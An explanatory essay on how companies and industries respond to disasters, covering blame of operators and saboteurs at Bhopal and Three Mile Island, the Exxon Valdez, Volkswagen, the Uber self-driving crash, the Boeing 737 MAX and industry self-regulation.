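# How industries respond to disasters: self-regulation, blame and counter-framing

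## What do industries do to defend themselves after a disaster?

After an industrial disaster, the company responsible and the other firms in its industry have to answer to courts, customers and legislators. They tend to give the same few answers whether the product is pesticide, oil, aircraft or social media. Most of these answers appeared after the gas leak at Bhopal, in central India.

Late on 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, began to leak from a storage tank at a plant on the edge of Bhopal, India. About 27 tonnes escaped overnight and drifted over nearby neighbourhoods, where thousands of people died. Union Carbide India Limited, which ran the plant, was 50.9% owned by an American company, Union Carbide Corporation. Around the twentieth anniversary, Union Carbide (2004) defended itself in a one-page statement. The company said that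 consultants had traced the leak to "deliberate sabotage", and that an Indian company had designed, built and managed the plant with Indian consultants and workers. It said every claim was closed because India's highest court had approved a settlement 15 years earlier. It also said that the money from selling its Indian shares had gone to a hospital for the victims, and that it was helping the rest of the chemical industry to spread Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme.

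### The fight over the cause

Union Carbide's claim that sabotage caused the Bhopal disaster is a counter-frame, an account of a disaster's cause or meaning that a company or industry offers to oppose one that supports outside control. The opposing account at Bhopal was that Union Carbide had let a dangerous plant run down to save money. The sabotage claim is an example of rogue-actor framing, a kind of counter-frame in which a company or industry blames one person or outside party for breaking the rules, implying that the system needs no change.

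Union Carbide came to this position gradually. In its first public account of the cause, in March 1985, the company said only that someone might have deliberately pumped water into the tank, which would have started the chemical reaction. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "We have not used the word 'sabotage'" (Los Angeles Times, *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*). By December the company was suggesting sabotage in a filing to a state commission of inquiry, and lawyers for the state government replied that Union Carbide was entirely to blame (Los Angeles Times, *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*). In July 1987 the company published a document with "Setting the Record Straight on Employee Sabotage" in its title (Union Carbide, 1987). By 2004 it was presenting sabotage as the only possible cause. Reuters Events reported that nobody ever proved the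 theory or named a suspect.

The sabotage theory could still be true. In *Impressions of Bhopal*, the chemical engineer Fiona Macleod (2014) counts at least four competing theories of how water got into the tank. According to the official Indian report, it leaked back through the pipes while workers washed out a filter. A disgruntled employee might instead have connected a hose to the tank. Water and other contaminants might have seeped in over several weeks. Or a worker might have mistaken a water line for a nitrogen line and attached it. Macleod calls the evidence for sabotage circumstantial and says everyone on shift that night hotly contested it. But she doesn't think anyone can now settle the question, because no independent team preserved the evidence and interviewed the witnesses at the time.

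Macleod is sure about the state of the plant. The tank was more than 80% full, although its design limit was 50%. The refrigeration was off, and so was the scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas. Maintenance workers had disconnected the flare, which should have burned the gas. Macleod argues that if those systems had been working, the leak would have been far less severe or would never have happened. Sabotage would explain the water in the tank but not why the refrigeration was off.

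The political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell argue in *Crisis exploitation* (2009) that crises produce "framing contests", in which governments and their critics offer competing accounts of what happened, who is responsible and what lessons follow. Each side wants to escape blame and defend the policies it already supports. The paper is about politicians, but a company is in much the same position after a disaster, and it also has to worry that anything it concedes in public may be used against it in court.

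### What there is to lose

Companies first try to limit how much they pay in liability. In 1986 the Indian government sued Union Carbide for about $3.3 billion on behalf of all the victims of the Bhopal gas leak. In 1989 it settled for $470 million, about a seventh of that. The company's legal position explains much of the gap. Union Carbide had already persuaded a New York judge to dismiss the American lawsuits in favour of Indian courts, but its assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, so collecting any more than that would have required American courts. The Indian judges also wanted money to reach destitute people quickly.

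The settlement stood even after the government's counts of deaths and injuries rose. According to the Supreme Court of India in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), the 1989 sum was based on estimates of about 3,000 deaths, 20,000 temporary disabilities and 50,000 minor injuries. By 2010 the government counted 5,295 deaths, 35,455 temporary disabilities and 527,894 minor injuries, though fewer permanent disabilities than the court had allowed for, and it asked for more money. The court refused, reasoning that only fraud could undo a settlement and that the government had not alleged fraud. It added that an earlier ruling had made the government responsible for any shortfall. Macleod puts the payment for a certified death at roughly 100,000 rupees, or $3,000, about five years' wages.

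Managers can also face prison. The 1989 Bhopal settlement ended both the civil and criminal cases, but the court revived the criminal ones in 1991 (Los Angeles Times, *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*). An Indian court convicted seven Indian managers in 2010. They appealed, and none had served time 14 years later, according to Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024). Union Carbide never appeared before the criminal court. Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, maintains that the two companies are legally separate and that it never owned or operated the plant.

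The second risk is losing reputation, and with it customers. One firm's accident can also hurt the sales, share price or political standing of other firms, an effect called spillover. This happens because outsiders usually can't tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so all chemical companies share a single reputation, which management scholars call a reputation commons.

An industry may also want to protect its autonomy, its freedom to set the rules it works under. Executives and their allies in government can worry about this long before anything goes wrong. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the promoters of American nuclear power in the mid-1950s, when utilities were only beginning to announce plans for reactors. They knew that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back by many years, but they also feared that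 strict rules would scare off private investors. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the technology, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might kill it at birth.

Keeping its autonomy may well be worth more to an industry than avoiding the compensation bill. One company pays a settlement once, but a new licensing regime costs every firm something every year, including the firms that never had an accident.

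### The firm and its industry want different things

Companies in the same industry have different interests after a disaster. The firm responsible faces the lawsuits, so it needs an account of the cause that clears it of negligence. It may argue that the accident could have happened to any company. That is about the worst argument it could make for its competitors, because it is a reason to inspect every plant. Competitors do better if the public concludes that the firm was unusually careless, which the firm can't admit while it is being sued.

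Blaming a disaster on sabotage can help both the company involved and the rest of its industry. According to Macleod's summary, Union Carbide argued in 1985 that no safety system can protect against deliberate malicious acts. If that is right, Union Carbide is not to blame and other chemical companies don't need to change anything. The sabotage theory could still be true, but its convenience is a reason to want better evidence than the company produced.

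### The usual responses

Six responses come up again and again:

- The company blames an individual or an outsider, such as an operator, a saboteur or a contractor.
- Rival firms distance themselves and tell legislators and customers that they work differently.
- The company buys advertising, to apologise or to publicise its clean-up.
- The company pays for scientific research on the damage. Sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor, which is the funding effect.
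- The company sets up a compensation fund, and often asks each claimant for a release, a signed promise not to sue in return for payment.
- The industry turns to self-regulation: its firms write rules for themselves and apply them through a body they fund.

In self-regulation, the body that sets the rules and checks compliance is called a self-regulatory organisation, and it sometimes has a government regulator above it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) fills this role for American nuclear utilities. Any such scheme has to deal with free riders, firms that benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work. Self-regulation may also serve as pre-emption, meaning voluntary action that makes a stricter law less likely. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" to mean federal law overriding state law.) In delegated certification, which falls between self-regulation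 and government control, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff approve parts of its product on the regulator's behalf, as happens with American aircraft.

This also happens outside heavy industry. In 2026, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, had to explain incidents of their own.

A response to a disaster can be both sincere and self-serving. In 1994, Union Carbide sold its shares in its Indian subsidiary, and the sale paid for a hospital that offers specialist care to victims of the Bhopal disaster. The sale also ended Union Carbide's ownership of the subsidiary, and the company has since argued that this left it with no liability for the site. According to Amnesty International, thousands of tonnes of toxic waste were still in and around the abandoned plant as of 2024.

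ICI, a British chemical company, had no connection to the Bhopal leak but still responded to it. In 1984 Macleod had just started work at an ICI fertiliser factory in Scotland. A few months after the leak, her managers played her team a recorded speech by the head of ICI, John Harvey-Jones, who said that if ICI could not afford to run a process safely, it should not run it at all. The factory later lost money and closed, plant by plant, but she recalls that its managers ran the plants properly until the end and didn't cut spending on training or maintenance. ICI had strong commercial reasons to avoid a similar disaster, but that doesn't make its safety work any less real.

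Results are a better test of an industry's response to a disaster than motives, which outsiders can rarely establish. For a compensation fund, the relevant results are how much money reached claimants and what they gave up to get it. For self-regulation, the relevant result is whether accidents fell faster among members than among comparable firms outside the scheme.

### Seven disasters

| Date | Disaster | Company | Toll | Main industry response |
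|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 1979 | Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Metropolitan Edison | Partial meltdown of a reactor; no immediate deaths | Nuclear utilities founded INPO |
| 2–3 December 1984 | Bhopal, India | Union Carbide | 5,295 dead (Indian government) to more than 22,000 (Amnesty International) | Union Carbide alleged sabotage; chemical firms took up Responsible Care |
| 24 March 1989 | Exxon Valdez, Alaska | Exxon | About 11 million US gallons of crude oil spilled | Exxon funded its own studies of the damage |
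| 20 April 2010 | Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico | BP (well operator), Transocean (rig owner) | 11 workers dead; largest marine oil spill in US history | BP agreed to a $20 billion compensation fund; rivals told Congress they would have drilled differently |
| 24 April 2013 | Rana Plaza, Bangladesh | Garment factories supplying Western brands | More than 1,100 dead | Brands signed factory-safety agreements |
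| March 2018 | Cambridge Analytica | Facebook | Data of up to 87 million users, by Facebook's estimate | Facebook blamed an outside app developer and apologised in newspaper advertisements |
| 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | Two 737 MAX crashes, Indonesia and Ethiopia | Boeing | 346 dead | Boeing at first drew attention to pilots and maintenance |

The tolls measure quite different harms, so the table does not rank the disasters. Nobody died in the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through a personality-quiz app, but it is included because the company's responses were so similar to the others.

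The estimates of the Bhopal death toll here range from 5,295 to more than 22,000. The Indian government gave the lower figure to the Supreme Court when it asked for more compensation. Amnesty International's estimates are much higher and have changed over time. *Clouds of injustice* (2004) put the dead at more than 7,000 within days and a further 15,000 in later years; the 2024 report gives as many as 10,000 within three days and more than 22,000 in all. The figures differ partly because Amnesty International includes people who died of the effects years afterwards, and doctors can't always tie such deaths to the gas. Another reason is that families had to prove that the gas had killed their relative, to a standard that, according to Macleod, used up much of the compensation in medical and legal costs, and officials never registered thousands of claims. The government had little reason to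 keep its figure low when it was asking for money, so 5,295 is probably best read as a minimum. Five victims' groups told the court in 2011 that the government's numbers were gross underestimates.

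## Why are operators and "rogue" employees blamed first?

When a company blames an operator, the explanation is easy to believe because the operator was usually there and often did make a mistake. The explanation may be true and still leave out most of the causes.

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, described two approaches to mistakes. The person approach looks for the cause in individuals and blames them for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. The system approach looks at the conditions people work under and tries to build defences that prevent errors or limit the damage. Two investigators can agree about who turned a valve, yet one may blame that person while the other asks why turning it seemed sensible at the time.

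The person approach is attractive to a company. If the cause was one shift's mistake, every other plant can keep running. Dismissing or retraining an operator also costs far less than redesigning a control room. In an earlier book chapter, *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) observed that writing another procedure or retraining staff at least lets managers be seen to act, and that blaming front-line workers deflects blame from the organisation.

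Blaming an operator is a poor defence against a claim for compensation, because American law generally makes employers pay for harm that their employees cause through carelessness at work. It is a better defence against the more serious charge that managers knew of a danger and ignored it, which can lead to punitive damages or prosecution. Blaming a saboteur is more useful still, because sabotage is not part of any employee's job, so the employer may not be liable for it.

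### The substitution test

Reason recommends a test devised by Neil Johnston for deciding whether blame is fair. The test is to imagine replacing the person who made the error with someone of comparable qualifications and experience, who sees events as they unfolded. If the substitute would probably have acted no differently, blaming the individual only hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure of not making the same kind of mistake.

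The substitution test is one step in a series of questions. Reason first asks whether the person intended both the act and the harm, which would make it sabotage or something similar. He then asks about drugs and alcohol, and whether the person knowingly broke safe operating procedures. If so, he asks whether those procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, because people routinely break rules that nobody could follow. The substitution test comes next. Even someone who fails it may have had poor training or too little experience. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, and Reason asks the questions about each one separately.

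### Three Mile Island

For Three Mile Island there is no need to imagine the substitute, because another crew had already faced almost the same situation.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began when a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, opened as it should have and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace it, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, leaving much of the core uncovered. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter, found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the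 pumps alone.

They cut the flow because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, which would remove the cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. A high level normally meant the system had plenty of water. But with a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the level rose while the reactor was losing coolant.

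Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had faced the same combination on 24 September 1977. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. All five licensed operators involved either helped to turn off the emergency pumps or went along with it. He writes that Babcock & Wilcox stressed not overfilling the system so strongly that an operator who ignored the rule would fail the company's certification exam.

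So the Three Mile Island operators pass the substitution test for cutting the flow. Derivan has an interest in saying so, because clearing them would also clear him. But the President's Commission also found that the Davis-Besse crew had interfered with the pumps, apparently because of the rising level.

The Three Mile Island crew compares less well with Derivan's on a second point, its failure to notice the open valve. Derivan's crew worked out what was wrong and shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes, though they had an easier problem because their reactor was at only 9% power. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. One of the plant's operators had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had done nothing. A sharper crew might have caught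 the leak sooner, but missing it was not reckless.

Other people had already seen the danger. After Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody passed clear instructions on to the operators.

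The President's Commission accepted that inappropriate operator action had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it rejected earlier investigations' view that operator error was the fundamental cause. It found that deficient training, confusing procedures, a failure to learn from earlier incidents and a badly designed control room lay behind the error, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the regulator responsible for these problems. It concluded that so many deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". It also pointed to a 1974 government study of reactor risk, whose estimates implied that such an accident could already be expected after the country's 400-odd reactor-years of operation. If that is right, a different crew that morning would probably have meant an accident on another day or at another plant.

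GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors of eight investigative reports, found broad agreement that the accident was caused by a mixture of equipment failure, poor design, inadequate training and bad procedures. Derivan thinks the Commission still let the supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, off lightly. He suspects, without offering direct evidence, that it wanted to stay out of the coming lawsuit between the plant's owner and the supplier.

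Metropolitan Edison, the utility, didn't blame only its own staff either. According to Time's *Human error is to blame*, a film at its visitor centre blamed "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures". This was close to the truth, but it also suited the utility, because blaming the equipment shifted some responsibility to the supplier, which the utility's parent company later took to court. A company has less reason to blame its own operators when another company might have to pay.

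### The sabotage case at Bhopal

Union Carbide's theory that a worker had sabotaged the Bhopal plant came from an investigation it paid the consultancy Arthur D. Little to carry out. One of the firm's consultants, Ashok Kalelkar (1988), presented the theory in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, a paper given at a chemical engineers' conference. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power*, a critique of the theory, objects that he appeared as an independent consultant although he had been on the company's own investigating team.

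In this account, a disgruntled off-duty employee removed a pressure gauge from the storage tank and ran water in through a hose. He meant to spoil a batch of chemicals and did not know he would cause a disaster. Macleod lists the evidence as a missing gauge, a hose left running, signs that someone had altered the log sheets, and a commotion during a tea break.

Much of the argument for sabotage consists of objections to the official filter-washing explanation. Under that explanation, the water would have had to climb 7 metres and travel about 150 metres through pipework. Critics say the pressure was too low and that closed valves stood in the way. Two months later, investigators drilled into the pipe at its lowest point and found no water. Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves were open that night, and that the heat and pressure of the reaction could have cleared the pipe.

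These are serious objections to the official explanation, but they don't prove sabotage, because there are at least two other ways the water could have got in. The altered logs don't prove it either, since workers might have changed them to hide an ordinary mistake of their own rather than a saboteur.

Indian officials and investigators were scornful when Union Carbide first suggested sabotage. One reply in the Los Angeles Times in December 1985 was to ask why a saboteur would know more than the company's own engineers. This objection doesn't apply to Kalelkar's version, in which the saboteur didn't understand what he was doing. Meanwhile, the Indian government was building a case that Union Carbide had taken design shortcuts at Bhopal and left out safety features it had installed at its West Virginia plant.

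Workers objected too. T. R. Chouhan, a former plant operator, published a book that blamed management for ignoring the plant's design and operating rules. According to Down To Earth's *A decade-old lie bared* (1995), the book included supporting testimony from 15 workers, including the man the company blamed.

Some people in India thought sabotage was possible. A December 1985 newspaper report, *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, quoted an employee of six years who said, "We cannot find any other way it could have happened", though a colleague said there was "no direct evidence". The former production manager, one of the seven Indians convicted in 2010, later blamed sabotage in his appeal. His lawyer told the court that the investigations behind the design-defect theory had been malicious (Singh, 2016, *India*).

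Almost everyone in this dispute had something to lose, including the workers on shift, who were possible suspects. That is a reason to discount all their accounts somewhat, though the company had the most money to spend on its version.

If there was a saboteur, Reason's first question would establish his guilt but very little about the company's. Union Carbide had audited the plant's safety in 1982 but had not followed up the recommendations, and a cost-saving programme in 1983 then cut staffing, maintenance and training.

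### A captain and some software engineers

The captain of the Exxon Valdez, Joseph Hazelwood, had been drinking ashore before his tanker sailed, and he had left the bridge when it struck a reef in March 1989. Exxon dismissed him within days. Alaska charged him with felony criminal mischief, operating a vessel while intoxicated, reckless endangerment and negligently discharging oil. In 1990 a jury acquitted him of everything except the negligent discharge.

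The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, was harder on Hazelwood than the jury was. It concluded that alcohol had impaired him and that he had failed to provide a proper navigation watch. But it also listed other causes, several of which he could not have fixed: the third mate's fatigue and excessive workload, Exxon's failure to provide a fit master and a rested and sufficient crew, a weak Coast Guard traffic service and a lack of effective pilotage.

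Blaming Hazelwood did little to help Exxon in court. Fishermen and other plaintiffs argued that the company had known about his drinking and left him in command. In 1994 a federal jury awarded punitive damages of $5,000 against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon. The Supreme Court cut Exxon's damages to about $500 million in 2008.

Volkswagen also blamed a few employees in 2015, after American regulators caught it using software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Michael Horn, the head of its American business, told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" had done it for reasons he didn't know. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and admitted that supervisors had been involved. American courts sent an engineer, James Liang, to prison for 40 months and a manager, Oliver Schmidt,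 for seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced one of them, the former head of diesel development, to four and a half years.

Individuals were still convicted in the Volkswagen case, so it does not support blaming only "the system". Horn's account was misleading because it put responsibility too far down the company.

### The moral crumple zone

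Automation makes it easier to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses Three Mile Island and other cases to describe how people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

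On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's own system was driving, and it had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

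The NTSB nevertheless listed Vasquez first in its probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

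The Uber safety driver was partly in a moral crumple zone. Many people would stop paying attention after hours of watching a car drive itself, and Uber should have planned for that. But she chose to look at a phone, and plenty of safety drivers would not have. It seems fair to me to give her some of the blame, but strange for her to carry all of the criminal liability.

The public may be inclined to divide blame in the same way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car shared between two drivers, human or machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, as happened in Uber's crash, participants blamed the machine less.

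Blaming others may work less well on investors. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Lee, Peterson and Tiedens examined the annual reports of 14 companies over 21 years. Share prices were higher a year later when companies had attributed bad results to internal causes they could control. This finding applies only loosely to disasters, because an annual report carries less legal risk than a statement about a fatal accident. The sample is also small, and well-run companies may find it easier to be candid. Still, the study suggests that blaming outside causes can reassure investors less than managers expect, perhaps because a company that admits to a problem also implies that it can fix it.

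### When an individual deserves the blame

Reason argues that workers should still be blamed and punished for a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage, substance abuse and reckless rule-breaking, and that their colleagues would not respect an amnesty that covered such acts. He proposes a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes safely and know which acts are unacceptable. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, defines the term similarly. Its definition protects acts that fit a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

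Blaming an individual is correct when that person had the training and the means to act otherwise, and either knowingly took an unjustifiable risk or did something a comparable colleague would not have done. This applies to executives as much as to operators. Finding a person at fault doesn't end the inquiry, because somebody hired, supervised and equipped them.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in *Just culture*, doubts that the line can be so clear. He argues that no act is culpable in itself, so it matters a great deal who judges it. After a disaster, a company is about the worst judge of its own operator, because the verdict affects how much the company will have to pay.

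American aviation deals with part of this problem by setting the rules in advance and separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot penalize them. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot reported it within 10 days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The scheme received more than 30,000 reports in 1995.

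Reason's evidence is mixed on whether more incident reporting leads to fewer accidents. In a Swedish study of workplace accidents, an incident-reporting scheme led to more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in the accident rate. After researchers trained workers to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe but no less frequent.

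## How did Boeing explain the 737 MAX crashes, and who should certify its aircraft?

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed within five months. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing at first maintained that the aircraft was safe and that crews only had to follow an existing procedure. This was partly true, so Boeing's explanation is harder to judge than most claims of operator error.

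### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than older 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measures this angle, but the original MCAS used only one sensor at a time.

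According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the sensor reading passed a threshold. It could then move the stabilizer for about 10 seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A broken sensor could keep reading high for the whole flight. To end the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor, and then adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel.

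On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it until the last few times, when they corrected too little. On the Ethiopian flight, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees. That crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing had by then told pilots to do, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected the motor. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

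### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, advises manufacturers that no single failure should be able to bring an aircraft down, so the lower rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor.

The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily notice the movement, hold the nose up without unusual strength or skill, and cancel the extra force straight away. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", one that keeps moving by itself. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, according to the House Committee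 on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement and not the sensor failure that could cause it. A real sensor failure also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these warnings might affect the pilots' response.

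Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second figure. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and he called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. Its pilots tried the change in a simulator, and the company kept the "major" rating.

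### The case against the pilots

Eight days after the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that listed the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and directed crews to the existing checklist. Neither the bulletin nor the emergency directive the FAA issued the next day mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November 2018, after many had asked for information.

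When Indonesian investigators released their preliminary findings later that month, Boeing's public statement drew attention to Lion Air's maintenance and to the crew who had flown the aircraft the day before. That crew had encountered the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Boeing pointed out that the investigators had not reported whether the pilots on the fatal flight had also used the switches.

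That November, Boeing officials also met the union that represents American Airlines pilots. One Boeing official denied that MCAS had a single point of failure, arguing that the software and the "trained pilot are part of the system". A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots hadn't even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

In April 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, accepted that false sensor data had activated MCAS on both flights and said Boeing was responsible for removing that risk. But later that month he said that in some cases pilots had not "completely" followed the procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, told a hearing in May that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. In September the journalist and former pilot William Langewiesche argued in The New York Times Magazine that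 both crashes were failures of airmanship, the judgement and basic flying skill that pilots need when something goes wrong.

The best argument for this view is that a pilot doesn't need to know why a stabilizer is moving to switch it off. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight knew nothing about MCAS and survived. The Ethiopian crew had less excuse, since Boeing's bulletin was four months old by then. They also left the engines at high power, and at the speed they reached, the force of the air made the stabilizer wheel extremely hard to turn by hand. The first officer had flown 737s for only 207 hours.

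The airlines had faults of their own. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. After the crash, a mechanic offered photographs as proof that he had repaired the sensor, but investigators found that the photographs showed a different aircraft.

The substitution test from the previous section is useful here too, because three crews faced the same failure. According to the NTSB, all three responded differently and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that survived let MCAS activate several times. Their captain used the cutout switches to turn the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The House committee credits an off-duty pilot in their cockpit's spare seat with recognising what was happening.

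Inexperience doesn't explain much of this. Both Lion Air pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a disabled jet on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the shock of a sudden emergency "is real and it is huge" and interferes with quick analysis. He thought pilots should be able to handle the unexpected, but manufacturers should first stop building traps into their aircraft.

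### What the investigators concluded

Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the earlier crew's failure to report everything that had happened. The investigators also criticised the pilots of the fatal flight for how they flew by hand, used checklists and communicated, and noted that the same weaknesses had appeared in training.

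Ethiopia's investigators faulted the crew much less. In their December 2022 final report, they attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor data. The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopians had neglected the pilots' performance. It believed the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time.

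This is the best independent support for Boeing's account. The NTSB's 2019 recommendations don't contradict it, because they concerned how Boeing and the FAA had assessed the design, and the NTSB stressed then that it was not analysing the pilots' actions. A crew may be able to recover from a failure that the designers should still have prevented. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX with every possible alert going off, to require the same of other manufacturers, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots.

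The House committee put most of the blame on Boeing and the FAA. Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's tone is harsh, but its most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records, which don't depend on the politics of whoever quotes them.

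Boeing's repair to MCAS used a second sensor that had been on the aircraft all along. An FAA official, quoted by Air101 (2019), told Congress that the new MCAS would compare both sensors and would not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it would activate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

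Pilot error probably contributed to both crashes, more clearly in Ethiopia than in Indonesia. Explaining the crashes as pilot error was still misleading, because the design required ordinary crews to respond faster, and with less information, than Boeing had good reason to expect.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough staff to check a new airliner by itself, so it delegates some certification work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees belong to a unit with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA sets the standards, decides which tasks to delegate and audits the work.

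Certification involves several kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the rules, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. The MCAS problem arose during design approval.

Some people in Boeing's unit knew about the risks. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid extra pilot training and closer scrutiny from the FAA. In June 2016 another asked colleagues what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. An engineer assured him, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The House committee found that such concerns did not reach the FAA.

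Pressure from the employer is an obvious danger of the arrangement. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. Muilenburg replied in Congress that 97% understood the process for reporting it. That is a weak answer, since people can know how to report pressure and still be under it.

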